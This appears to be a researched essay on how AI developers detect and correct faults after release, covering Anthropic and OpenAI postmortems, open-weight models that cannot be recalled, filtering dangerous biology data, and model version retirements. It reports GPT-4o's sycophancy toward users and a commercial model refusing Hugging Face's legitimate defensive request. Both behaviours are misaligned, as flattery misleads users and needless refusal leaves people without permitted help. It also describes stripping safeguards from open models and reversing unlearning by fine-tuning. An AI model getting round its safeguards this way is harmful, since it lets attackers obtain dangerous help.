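OpenAI recognised the GPT-4o fault quickly, partly because anyone could see it in a screenshot. Other faults have been much harder to tell apart from models' ordinary mistakes.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. The longest-lasting one began on 5 August, when Anthropic's systems started sending about 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. A routine change on 29 August misdirected many more requests, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

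Anthropic had tried the changes on small groups first, as it normally does, but its tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not easily distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, after the complaints became more frequent and persistent. By then, two more bugs were causing different symptoms on different systems, and the complaints didn't point to any single cause. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which left them fewer examples to study. The company began deploying a fix on 4 September.

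Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a bug introduced on 26 March 2026 in Claude Code, the company's tool for programmers. A change was meant to clear Claude's earlier reasoning once when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it kept clearing the reasoning at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It occurred only in sessions that had been left idle, and two unrelated experiments inside the company made it harder to reproduce. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

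On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction telling Claude Code to keep its answers short. Weeks of internal testing had shown no problem. Anthropic ran a broader set of tests while investigating the complaints. One of them showed a 3% drop in performance, and the company removed the instruction.

| Fault | Introduced | Recognised | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy in GPT-4o | 24 April 2025 | 27 April | First patch on 27 April; rollback complete about 29 April |
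| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | Investigation opened in late August | Fix deployed from 4 September; complete on Anthropic's own platforms by 16 September |
| Claude Code losing its earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | Cause confirmed after more than a week of investigation | 10 April |
| Instruction that made Claude Code less capable | 16 April 2026 | By 20 April | 20 April |

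In the server case, recognising the fault took longer than starting to fix it. None of the four faults needed a new model, because each developer could change its service's instructions or software, or restore an earlier version. A fault in the weights can take longer to remove, especially if it spreads from one model to the next.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mostly harmless fault of this kind. After launching GPT-5.1 in November 2025, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175%. The rise did not seem especially alarming, and the company traced the cause only after GPT-5.4 used the word even more. The main source was an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but two-thirds of its uses of the word. In training that personality, OpenAI had unknowingly rewarded metaphors about creatures, and the habit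 had spread to answers given without the personality.

OpenAI retired the personality in mid-March 2026, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and developed the same habit. The company had to add an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to reduce mentions of goblins. Rolling back one version would not have fixed the problem, because the previous model had it too. If the habit had been dangerous, four months of slow investigation would have mattered much more.

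### Rare faults and slow faults

Having many users helps a developer find rare faults, which appear right away but in only a small share of conversations. It helps much less with slow faults, which cause harm only after someone has used the model for a long time.

Suppose a fault occurs at random in one conversation in 100,000. The chance that it occurs in none of n conversations is (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 300,000. A developer therefore needs about 300,000 conversations for a 95% chance that the fault will occur at least once. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the number needed is roughly three divided by the rate of the fault.

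This example compares a trial of 10,000 people with a release to 100 million. In both, everyone starts on the same day and has five conversations a day, spread evenly around the clock.

| | Trial of 10,000 people | Release to 100 million people |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations per day | 50,000 | 500 million |
| Time needed for a 95% chance that the rare fault occurs | 6 days | 52 seconds |
| Average number of times the rare fault occurs per day | 0.5 | 5,000 |
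| Time before a harm that takes 90 days of use appears | 90 days | 90 days |
| People exposed to the slow harm by then | 10,000 | 100 million |

For rare faults, this supports Gans's point that people learn about harms through use. The rule may even overstate how long discovery takes, because someone looking for a way past a model's safeguards does not send requests at random.

But a fault can occur without anyone recognising or reporting it. If only one in 100 people who encounter the fault reports it, the developer needs about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of receiving at least one report. That would take 600 days in the trial and less than an hour and a half in the full release. The full release still produces a report sooner, but the developer then has to notice it among the many complaints from 100 million users.

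A large release doesn't speed up investigation the way it speeds up detection. If engineers take three days to understand and correct the fault after the first report, it will occur about 15,000 more times in the large release and once or twice in the trial. The large release therefore reveals the fault much sooner but still does far more damage before the correction. Whether that matters depends on the fault. Finding a bug quickly might be worth 15,000 strange metaphors, but not 15,000 sets of working instructions for a weapon.

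Having more users doesn't make the slow harm appear any earlier. If it affects one user in 1,000 after 90 days, the trial should produce about ten cases, probably enough for someone to notice if the developer is looking for them. The large release should produce about 100,000 cases after the same 90 days.

Drug regulators deal with the same problem by setting minimums for the number of patients and the length of treatment. *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines* describes an international guideline for medicines intended for long-term use. The guideline requires 1,000 to 1,500 patients in total, including at least 300 treated for six months and 100 for a year.

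*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, describes the rule of three. If a trial finds no cases of a side effect, the highest plausible rate is three divided by the number of patients. If none of 1,500 patients has an immediate side effect, its true rate is probably below one in 500. But if the effect takes a year to appear and only 100 patients were treated for that long, the true rate could be as high as three in 100. Even a careful trial therefore provides little information about a harm that is both slow and uncommon.

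A fault that is both rare and delayed would be the hardest kind to find in an AI model. If a harm affects one user in 100,000 after 90 days, a trial of 10,000 people has less than a 10% chance of including a single case. Only a very large release is likely to reveal it, and by then everyone in that release has been using the model for three months.

### Harms that build up with use

There is some direct evidence that short tests can mislead developers about the effects of long use. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,028 British adults talked to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made five versions of the model, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship, and randomly assigned one to each person.

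After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Over the same month, people became sadder about their conversations ending, and the sadness grew faster among those using the warm versions. The increase came mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so it may partly reflect the end of the study. The conversations had no discernible benefit for their psychological or social health.

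Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences developers typically use in training overestimate how much people will approve of relationship-seeking behaviour in the long run. A test lasting one conversation would have made the warm versions look much better than they did a month later. The study had about 2,000 participants, which suggests that a developer looking for slow effects needs a long study more than an enormous number of users.

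Other effects may take longer to measure. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* appeared in November 2026, four years after the launch of ChatGPT. Researchers had people stop using AI for two weeks and found that they became less lonely than a control group. Among the 442 participants who completed a later survey, the difference remained two weeks after people had resumed their usual use. The study found no significant effect on emotional state or on some other measures of well-being, so it does not show that AI use is harmful overall.

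*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed people who use chatbots for company and found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, through less contact with other people. The heaviest users at the start were also the most likely to continue. Unlike the other two studies, this one was not an experiment, so it can't rule out that people who were already becoming unhappy were more likely to keep turning to a chatbot.

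Slow harms of this kind are also hard to report. A user who sees Thai characters in an English answer knows something has gone wrong and can complain. Someone who has become lonelier over a year can't easily tell whether a chatbot contributed, and may never think of the loneliness as a product fault. To find out, researchers have to compare AI users with similar non-users, and fast adoption leaves fewer non-users to study. They can still ask some users to stop for a while, but an effect that took years to build up may not disappear in two weeks.

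## Copies that cannot be called back: open-weight models

Even when a fault takes months to find, a developer can correct it in a hosted model in an evening, but may never be able to correct every copy of an open-weight model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025. OpenAI rolled back the sycophantic GPT-4o update within days. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published that August. People now download that model more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models.

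For open-weight models, premise 3 is only half right. After the first outside download, the developer can no longer fully recall the model, even if few other people download it. But how far a later patch spreads does depend on adoption, because each holder has to choose to install it.

### From download to product

A published model often passes through several hands before it reaches the people who use it, and different corrections fail along the way.

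The developer can't switch off or roll back a copy that someone has downloaded. It can publish a filter alongside the weights, but as Casper and colleagues point out, anyone running the model can disable the filter. If the developer deletes the download page, new users get the model elsewhere.

People looking for a model that has been taken down may find it elsewhere, because anyone with a copy can upload it under another account or to another site. Pirate Face, a website that offers models as torrents (files that users pass directly to one another), advertises links that "can never be taken down". The claim is exaggerated, since a torrent works only while somebody keeps sharing the file, but the developer has no way to make everyone stop.

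Other people compress the model, usually by quantization, which stores each weight less precisely so that the model fits on a laptop or phone. Correcting the original weights doesn't change these compressed copies. Someone, often a volunteer with no link to the developer, has to compress the corrected version, and users have to download the new file.

Fine-tuning makes a correction harder to adopt, because the holder has put work into the faulty version. Many people store their fine-tuning in an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the original model. *Heirloom* (2026) reports that when researchers copied users' adapters from one version of a small model, Qwen3-4B, to a refreshed version, accuracy fell by 7.2 percentage points and 18 of the 19 users got worse results. The loss was only 0.8 points when the new model was taught to reproduce the old one's behaviour on stored inputs.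 That is encouraging for ordinary upgrades, but if the old behaviour includes the fault, this method could copy the fault as well.

A holder who installs a safety patch can undo it by accident. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published the framework jointly with Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models.

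Some people merge models by combining the weights of two or more into one. The merged model may inherit a fault from any of the originals. The developer of an original model can correct only that model, so whoever made the merge has to redo it with the corrected version to get the fix.

Finally, companies and hobbyists build models into products. A person using an app may not know which model it contains, and usually only the app's maker can replace it. The maker may also have got the model from someone other than its developer. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study by the AI security company 10a Labs, identified 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use models stripped of their safeguards. The instructions for 43% of them mentioned Ollama, a program with its own catalogue of ready-to-run models, and the instructions for 14% mentioned direct downloads from Hugging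 Face. Most of these apps' makers would probably not see a warning on the model's original download page.

### Why slow adoption does not preserve recall

Suppose each holder of a faulty model has a 99% chance of deleting it if the developer asks, and each decides independently. With n holders, the chance that no copy survives is 0.99ⁿ. That is about 90% for ten holders, 37% for 100, and one in 23,000 for 1,000.

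Real releases are less favourable, because the people most likely to refuse a recall include those who want the model for its dangerous abilities, and any one of them can publish the file again. A developer is therefore hardly more able to recall a model with a few thousand downloads than one with millions.

Unlike a recall, a patch does some good even if only half the holders install it. In the example below, a million people eventually download a model, and its developer publishes a corrected version on day 60. Everyone who downloads the model after that gets the corrected version, and half of the earlier holders update.

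| | Slow adoption | Fast adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads before the correction | 100,000 | 800,000 |
| Early holders who update | 50,000 | 400,000 |
| Holders still running the faulty version | 50,000 | 400,000 |
| Can the developer recall every copy? | No | No |

Fast adoption leaves eight times as many faulty copies in use. The gap would be smaller if heavier use exposed the fault sooner, as Gans's argument about learning by doing suggests it might.

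How much a patch helps also depends on the fault. If a model gives wrong drug doses, nearly everyone with a copy would want the fix, so the developer's main problem is reaching them. Raising the update rate from 50% to 95% would solve most of that problem. It would do very little about a model that gives accurate advice on making a pathogen, because the people who would use that advice will never install the patch.

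### How fast copies and derivatives accumulate

Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked downloads of about 1,500 open language models. The running total rose from 339 million in March 2025 to 2.04 billion in March 2026, so about five-sixths of the downloads came in the final year, at an average of 4.7 million a day. They filtered out suspicious spikes in the data up to July 2025 but not in the later data, and this change may account for some of the growth.

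These figures don't measure the number of copies or users, because every request for a model's files counts as a download. An automated test that fetches the same model each night adds 365 downloads a year, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers adds one. Still, about three-quarters of the downloads were of models with fewer than ten billion parameters, many of them small enough to run on hardware an individual can own.

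A model's downloads tend to come early. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) found that for several DeepSeek models, total downloads climbed for some weeks and then began to level off, as people who wanted the model already had it and newcomers chose something more recent. If a fault surfaces after three months, most of the downloads may already have happened. For such faults, premise 2 looks stronger for open-weight models than it did for hosted ones.

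Many downloads are of models that someone has already altered. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 21% of downloads on Hugging Face to fine-tuned models, 16% to models that somebody had trained further on general data, and 4% to compressed ones. About 7% were of models that had been altered two or more times. If an original model has a fault, its developer can't patch the altered versions directly.

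Models stripped of their safeguards have multiplied particularly fast. Between January 2024 and March 2026, 10a Labs found 3,471 of them on Hugging Face, plus 8,164 compressed versions, or about 2.4 for each uncompressed model. Until late 2025, making one took some knowledge of a model's internals. Then a tool called Heretic reduced the job to a single command, and the number made each month rose from about 89 to about 338. The totals are counts of Hugging Face pages, so they may include the same weights more than once.

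### How many holders move to a newer version

Ideally, data would show how many holders of a model with a known fault installed the correction. The closest evidence is about how often software developers change their models for any reason. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,814 pairs of successive releases from 310 open-source projects that contain downloaded models.

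| | Downloaded models | Ordinary code libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Release pairs with any change | 14.4% | 38.1% |
| Additions, as a share of all changes | 89% | 38% |
| Removals, as a share of all changes | 8% | 23% |
| Replacements by a different model or library, as a share of all changes | 3% | 0.3% |
| Updates to a newer version of the same library, as a share of all changes | No such category | 39% |

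Projects mostly added models and kept the old ones. Only 5.1% of the release lines (successive versions of the same program) ever replaced one model with another, and 8.2% removed one. Developers documented just 17% of removals, so even a project's maintainers might struggle to work out when a faulty model had been in use.

Most of the 95% of developers probably had no known fault to correct, and it is reasonable to leave a working model alone, so this figure doesn't show that they would ignore a serious warning. The last row of the table may matter more. Code libraries have a routine for small corrections, in which the name stays the same and the version number goes up. Banyongrakkul and colleagues had no equivalent category for models, where moving to a corrected version can mean choosing and testing what is in effect a new component.

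An established process for releasing updates doesn't guarantee that people will install them. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that people still downloaded 2023 versions of Keras, a machine-learning library, more often than most newer versions, even after its makers had fixed critical security flaws.

### Leaks, mirrors and delisting

Meta's LLaMA is the standard example of a developer losing control of a model before it was widely adopted. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights to researchers who requested them instead of releasing them openly, and relatively few people had a copy. The weights leaked online one week later (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, 2024). Restricting downloads to approved users lowers the chance of a leak, but each user still has a complete model, and a single leaked copy can supply everyone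 else.

Websites that host models can delist them by removing their pages, but removing one account's models leaves the copies in other accounts. By March 2026, an account called Triangle104 had published 936 compressed versions of models without safeguards on Hugging Face, 11% of all those that 10a Labs found. The account and its models have since disappeared from the site. But an account called mradermacher had published three times as many, including versions of some of the same models. For example, both had repackaged a model that the company Venice.ai commissioned, and the site had 73 repackaged versions of that model.

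10a Labs concludes that repackaged models persist whatever happens to the originals. Its counts of existing copies make this very plausible, though they don't measure how many survive a removal.

Delisting can still reduce casual use. The number of new applications using these models began to accelerate in mid-2025, before Heretic increased the supply and around the time Ollama made such models easy to install. One model family, Dolphin, was behind 30% of the applications, mainly because Ollama's catalogue included it by default. If convenience matters this much, removing a model from the two or three most convenient places should put off many people who would not bother to search for a torrent, though it would do less to stop someone with a strong motive.

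The host also has to find the model and decide to act. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported in November 2026 that Hugging Face had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks while many similar ones remained. In July, the site hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having no safeguards. A host that deletes a faulty original can also miss altered versions, because uploaders don't reliably carry over the original's restrictions on use.

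### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

Because a developer can't recall an open-weight model, it has good reason to remove dangerous abilities before publishing it. Unlearning is meant to erase such abilities from a trained model. But Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, note that people can reverse it by fine-tuning the model on fewer than 100 examples.

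In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to stop models from learning the material in the first place. (Kyle O'Brien, who led this study, is not the O'Brien of *Deployment corrections*.) They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one on all the data. For the others, they first filtered out biology documents that might help someone make a weapon.

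The filter started with a list of technical terms drawn from 24,453 documents on such topics. The stricter version discarded any document with two or more of the terms, which removed about 8% of documents from the main phase of training and 9% from a shorter final phase. A more selective version used a small AI classifier to check suspect documents in the final phase and keep the harmless ones, which lowered the share removed from that phase to about 5%. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

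On multiple-choice tests, the filtered models scored much lower than the unfiltered model on the dangerous topics and about as well on everything else. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of the relevant science. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of this training, while earlier defences had typically failed within a few hundred. Ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly weakened a rival defence but had no such effect on the filtered models.

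These are strong results, but several limits matter for a public release:

- The filtered models could still use dangerous information when somebody supplied it in the prompt, as a search tool might. A second defence called circuit-breaking helped with this, but no combination withstood fine-tuning and supplied information together.
- The fine-tuning attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, so a determined attacker could afford a much longer one. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues think the harder part would be assembling good training data. The set they used, together with its tests, had cost its makers over $200,000.
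- The models were small, and the tests measured knowledge that stands in for weapons expertise, not the ability to build anything. Casper and colleagues cite a separate study in which a form of filtering proved ineffective for gpt-oss.
- Filtering seems to work for precise technical facts and much less well for general tendencies such as producing toxic text.

Filtering also has a limit that better engineering won't remove, because a developer can filter out only the dangers it has thought of. Premise 1 is about faults that nobody noticed before release. Filtering out biology terms, for example, would not have prevented GPT-4o's flattery. Filtering reduces how often a developer would want a recall, but it doesn't make any recall easier.

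### Finding the copies

Some developers and researchers are working on ways to trace a model's descendants. A developer can hide a watermark in the weights, or train the model to give a specific response that serves as a fingerprint. Researchers can also compare two sets of weights and infer whether one descends from the other. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* acknowledges that people can defeat these methods with some effort.

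Tracing is most useful for notifying people who would welcome a correction, such as a company that bought an app without knowing what was inside it. It works best on public models. Lambert and Brand, for example, identified derivatives by a Hugging Face tag that names the parent model. This method misses a fine-tuned copy on a company's private server, and finding a copy doesn't give the developer any power over it.

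When copies of a model cannot be recalled or patched, people can still reduce the harm those copies do, which Bernardi and colleagues call adaptation. If a model is good at writing fraudulent emails, for instance, companies can train staff to spot them and limit how many employees can open sensitive files. This takes time, and the people who pay for it are usually not the ones who released the model.

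### The case for publishing weights

Losing the ability to recall a model is a drawback of publishing its weights, but it does not settle whether developers should publish them. Supporters of open release can point to large benefits, some of which relate directly to correcting models.

Open weights help outsiders find faults. Researchers can examine a model's internal workings, test it in ways an API doesn't allow, and check the developer's claims. Faults could therefore be discovered sooner, which is the subject of premise 2. But the developer no longer sees how people use the model. OpenAI noticed GPT-4o's sycophancy over a weekend by watching its own service. With an open-weight model, it would have depended on outsiders to report the problem. Open release therefore probably helps more with faults that experts can find by inspection than with those that show up only in patterns of use.

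Local control lets a holder fix a fault without waiting for the developer and do legitimate work that a hosted model refuses. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that in July 2026, a commercial model declined to help Hugging Face defend itself against an attacker, so the company used Z.AI's open-weight GLM 5.2 instead. But attackers get the same control, so they can remove necessary refusals just as defenders can remove unhelpful ones.

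Users of open-weight models also don't have to depend on one supplier. Anyone may host gpt-oss, and *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that the US government can run it on classified networks without an internet connection or a relationship with OpenAI. Users also have many alternatives, with Chinese models alone accounting for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, according to Stan (2026) in *Hugging Face CEO*.

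However, users who don't depend on a supplier can still depend on its model. Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 46% of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked up to March 2026, and 69% of new derivatives that February. A flaw shared across that family would appear in the products of many companies that have no dealings with Alibaba or with each other. Copies on disconnected networks are also the hardest to patch.

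The clearest advantage of open-weight models is protection from sudden withdrawal. Neither a developer's business decision nor a government order to the developer can stop a downloaded model from working. Scientists value this because they can repeat an experiment on the same model years later. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) points out that a known set of weights is "*fixed* by definition", but warns that an open-weight model can still become unavailable. Only people who keep their own copy and can run it are protected. Someone who uses an open-weight model through another company's servers can lose access suddenly.

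Users have this protection only because their copies cannot be recalled, so no release can offer it and still allow recall. But open weights may make hosted models easier to recall. A hospital with a tested open-weight fallback would suffer less if its hosted model disappeared, so the developer or government deciding whether to withdraw that model would have less harm to weigh against doing so.

Another argument concerns marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to what people can already do. If an open-weight model only repeats what search engines and existing models offer, recalling it would achieve little, so being unable to recall it matters little. This is a good defence of most releases, since most models are well behind the best, but it is weaker for a model near the frontier. A release should also be compared with what people can actually get. If a hosted model has the same dangerous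 ability but is filtered and can be switched off, an open-weight version adds risk even though its abilities are not new. A series of releases can also add a lot of risk even if each one adds only a little.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that closing access, on its own, pushes the danger into places that are harder to see and govern. This is plausible when comparable weights are already circulating, because the people who want them will keep trading them. It is less convincing for an unpublished model, because people don't yet have its weights to trade.

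Finally, old models fall out of use. On OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, Meta's share of the text processed by leading open models fell from 37% in January 2025 to zero a year later. Those users could switch easily, and did so without a recall. People who build on models move more slowly. Meta's Llama still accounted for about 10% of new derivatives through early 2026, despite few new releases. In Banyongrakkul and colleagues' study, the model developers added most often was a version of BERT, which Google published in 2018.

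Newer models partly substitute for a recall of older ones with everyday faults, though this takes a year or more. They help much less when an older model has a dangerous ability, because old copies remain as capable as they were at release, and someone who wants help with a weapon only needs a model that is good enough.

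## Software built on a particular model version

A company that builds a product on a hosted model has no copy of the weights, so it can't keep a faulty version running once the developer removes it. A correction may break the product, however. For these companies, premise 3 is about how much work that breakage causes and whether the work grows as more companies build on the model.

### How a product comes to depend on a version

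A company's software usually starts to depend on a particular model version through the prompt, the instructions the software sends with each request. The company adjusts the prompt until the answers suit its product, so the prompt becomes tailored to how that version responds. Other parts of the software then rely on the form of those answers.

*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers' employer, the software company Verint, replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a question-answering system that handles 5.3 million chats a month. Every answer must be in XML, a structured format that other software can read. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models couldn't produce it consistently, so Verint dropped them before comparing the candidates' accuracy.

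A new version may also reject settings that the old one accepted. Many programs set a "temperature", which controls how much a model's answers vary. Anthropic removed this setting from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, which returns an error if a request includes it.

Fine-tuning ties a product to a model version more tightly, because the extra training works only on the model that received it. A customer who loses that model can normally fine-tune its replacement. But OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service, and from 6 January 2027 even active customers won't be able to start new training. Customers who lose a fine-tuned model after that will have to rely on better prompts or fine-tune a model elsewhere.

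Some of the dependence is organisational. Verint considers only models that have passed its internal checks on bias, privacy, compliance, licensing and cost, and it needs them to be available in every region where it has customers. Claude 4.5 Haiku gave the most accurate answers of the finalists but was unavailable in three of the four non-US regions compared. If a regulator has approved a product that uses a particular version, the company may need to submit new evidence before it can change the model.

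Scientists also depend on particular model versions. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) examined 20,575 papers that used closed models from major providers. By June 2026, 72% of them relied on at least one deprecated model and 34% on at least one that had been shut down. For 1,348 papers, every closed model used was no longer available.

### How much behaviour changes between versions

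In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou found large differences between the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on several tasks. Recent models still change a good deal between versions. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) had two versions of Claude Opus review the same 24 research papers, and told both that about 30% of submissions are accepted and that their ratings should reflect this. Opus 4.6 accepted 92% of the papers and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. Nineteen papers went from accept to reject, and none went from reject to accept.

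The researchers also tried other instructions and a different system prompt, but none made the new version behave like the old one. These changes moved each model's acceptance rate by at most 25 points, while the gap between the two versions stayed between 43 and 79 points.

The sample is small, but the effect is very large. Opus 5.5 was much closer to the 30% target, so it was arguably better. But correcting a fault can break software that has adapted to it, so a company that had set its thresholds to suit Opus 4.6's generous ratings would still have had to reset them.

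Smaller differences can also cause trouble. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a limited manual test of several Claude versions, found that Sonnet 4 sometimes wrote JavaScript when asked for Python, and that Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data. One database function passed every test with Sonnet 4 and failed one the next day. The paper takes this as a sign of a silent change in Anthropic's systems, but it could equally be chance. Chen and colleagues found that the same version gave a different answer 2.8% or 7.0% of the time when they asked again, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

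The same paper describes how Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 through an alias twice, two months apart. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed between the two tests.

A snapshot's behavior is more stable, but it can still change. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) used a fixed Claude snapshot that reasoned before answering in 59% of runs in June, but in every run in the configuration the researchers later recovered. They attribute the shift to the software that serves the model and conclude that fixing a model's weights does not fix its behavior.

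### How much notice customers get

Developers regularly retire model versions that aren't faulty, and these retirements show how customers cope with losing a version. The table includes Amazon Web Services (AWS), which resells many companies' models through Amazon Bedrock. AWS's *Model lifecycle* covers models launched on Bedrock since 7 September 2026, and *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* covers those launched earlier. Some of Google's dates come from Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements.

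| Company | Minimum notice | Recent example | Requests after the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months for generally available models; three for specialised variants; as little as two weeks for previews | GPT-5 and o3: notice on 11 June 2026, removal due on 11 December 2026 | Fail |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Sonnet 4.5: notice on 30 September 2026, removal on 30 November 2026 | Fail |
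| Google | An "earliest" date for stable models; two weeks for previews | Gemini 2.5 Pro: notice on 2 November 2026, replaced from 1 December 2026 | Go to a newer model, in recent cases |
| AWS | Six months for older models; six months or 45 days for newer ones | Claude Sonnet 4.5: notice on 8 October 2026, removal due on 8 April 2027 | Fail |

OpenAI's June notice covers aliases as well as snapshots. The alias gpt-5 just points to the August 2025 snapshot, so both stop working on the same day. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer asked whether switching from a GPT-5 mini snapshot to its alias would be a safe way to migrate. It wouldn't be, because the notice covers the alias too. The developer was also worried about the recommended replacement's higher price.

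The recommendations changed during the notice period. For GPT-5 nano, the smallest model in the family, OpenAI first recommended GPT-5.4 nano as the replacement. By August it recommended a GPT-5.6 model instead, and by November a GPT-6 model. On 1 October, it announced that it would also retire GPT-5.4 nano, in April 2027. A customer who had promptly followed the first recommendation would have to migrate again.

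Some customers get less time than the general policy suggests. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove several GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots three months later, on 14 January 2027. In March 2023, it gave three days' notice that it would remove its early Codex models.

Google has handled several recent retirements differently, by sending requests for the old model to a newer one. On 8 October 2026, it deprecated Gemini 3.7 Flash, eight weeks after its release, and began sending all requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. In September, it had said that its Gemini 2.5 models were "not deprecated" and would stay available until further notice, but by December it was sending requests for two of them to newer models and charging the newer models' prices.

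When a provider retires a model version, rerouting makes the old name an alias for a replacement model. The customer's requests don't fail merely because the old model is gone, but they go to a model the customer may never have tested. Google warned that the replacements for Gemini 2.5 also included API changes that could break existing code.

Resellers set their own retirement dates, which can be months after the developer's. AWS plans to offer Claude Opus 4.1 until 8 January 2027, five months after Anthropic removed it from its own API. As of June 2026, Microsoft planned to keep the GPT-5 snapshot until February 2027, eight weeks past OpenAI's date. If a version had a serious fault, the developer would need these companies to withdraw it too. AWS's terms for GPT-6.1 Sol already provide for this by following OpenAI's retirement terms, including the exception for safety.

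### Postponed retirements

Developers and resellers often keep a version longer than they first planned:

- OpenAI said in June 2023 that it would retire the first GPT-4 snapshot in June 2024 at the earliest. It shut the snapshot down on 26 March 2026.
- OpenAI first scheduled the removal of codex-mini-latest for 16 January 2026 and then moved it to 12 February.
- Microsoft planned to retire two GPT-4o snapshots on 31 March 2026, according to *Action Required*, a notice to users of the software platform Kore.ai. By June, Microsoft's date for them was 1 October.
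- Google's *Gemini deprecations* gave February 2026 as the earliest shutdown date for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Google shut it down on 1 June.

This pattern fits premise 4, the claim that the cost of a correction delays it. But the companies didn't give reasons for these dates, and an "earliest" date was not a promise to act on that day. None of these retirements was meant to remove a dangerous fault, so waiting did the companies little harm. Delaying an urgent correction would be much more serious.

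### What software makers do when a version retires

In the largest study of these migrations, *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched GitHub for code changes that moved software away from retired models. Kim matched 5,139 changes to official announcements by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and 3,933 of those changes concerned models that had already been shut down. Two people checked a sample of 300 and judged that only 62% were genuine migrations, so Kim adjusted the estimates to allow for false matches.

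About 82% of the migrations came after the shutdown date, and the typical one was 39 days late. Popular projects did no better than obscure ones. Of the late migrations, 9% came within a week of the shutdown, 27% within a month and 55% within three months.

Among the genuine late migrations in the sample, 40% repaired a product in use, while 45% looked like planned changes with no mention of a failure, so the 82% figure doesn't mean that 82% of products broke. Kim excluded changes made more than 30 days before the announcement, which leaves out teams that had already moved to something better. On the other hand, the sample omits projects whose owners never repaired them, and public code may not represent what large companies run in private.

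Some failures are easy to miss. One application that identified dog breeds handled the error from the retired model by answering "Golden Retriever" every time. Other programs returned nothing or showed users an apology.

Longer notice seems to help, though less consistently than Kim's headline figures suggest. These are some of the unadjusted results:

| Retired model or service | Notice in days | Migrations made after shutdown |
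|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 79% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114 | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 | 59% |
| GPT-4 vision preview | 183 | 97% |
| OpenAI's Assistants API | 365 | 14% |

Kim estimates that multiplying the notice period by 2.7 cuts the odds of a late migration by about three-quarters. The Assistants API strongly influences this result, and it is an unusual case because it was a whole way of building assistants, not a model. Leaving it required a rewrite, which may have made people plan ahead. The simple average of the late shares is 87% for the five retirements with 60 to 76 days' notice and 77% for the five with 179 to 234 days, so most people were late even with longer notice.

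### How much work a migration takes

Most of the code changes Kim found were small. The 78% of applications that only sent prompts to a model needed a median of six added lines in two files. Agents and other applications that called tools needed 63 added lines, and those that searched a collection of documents needed 155. Fine-tuned applications needed 693, because their old training was useless on the new model.

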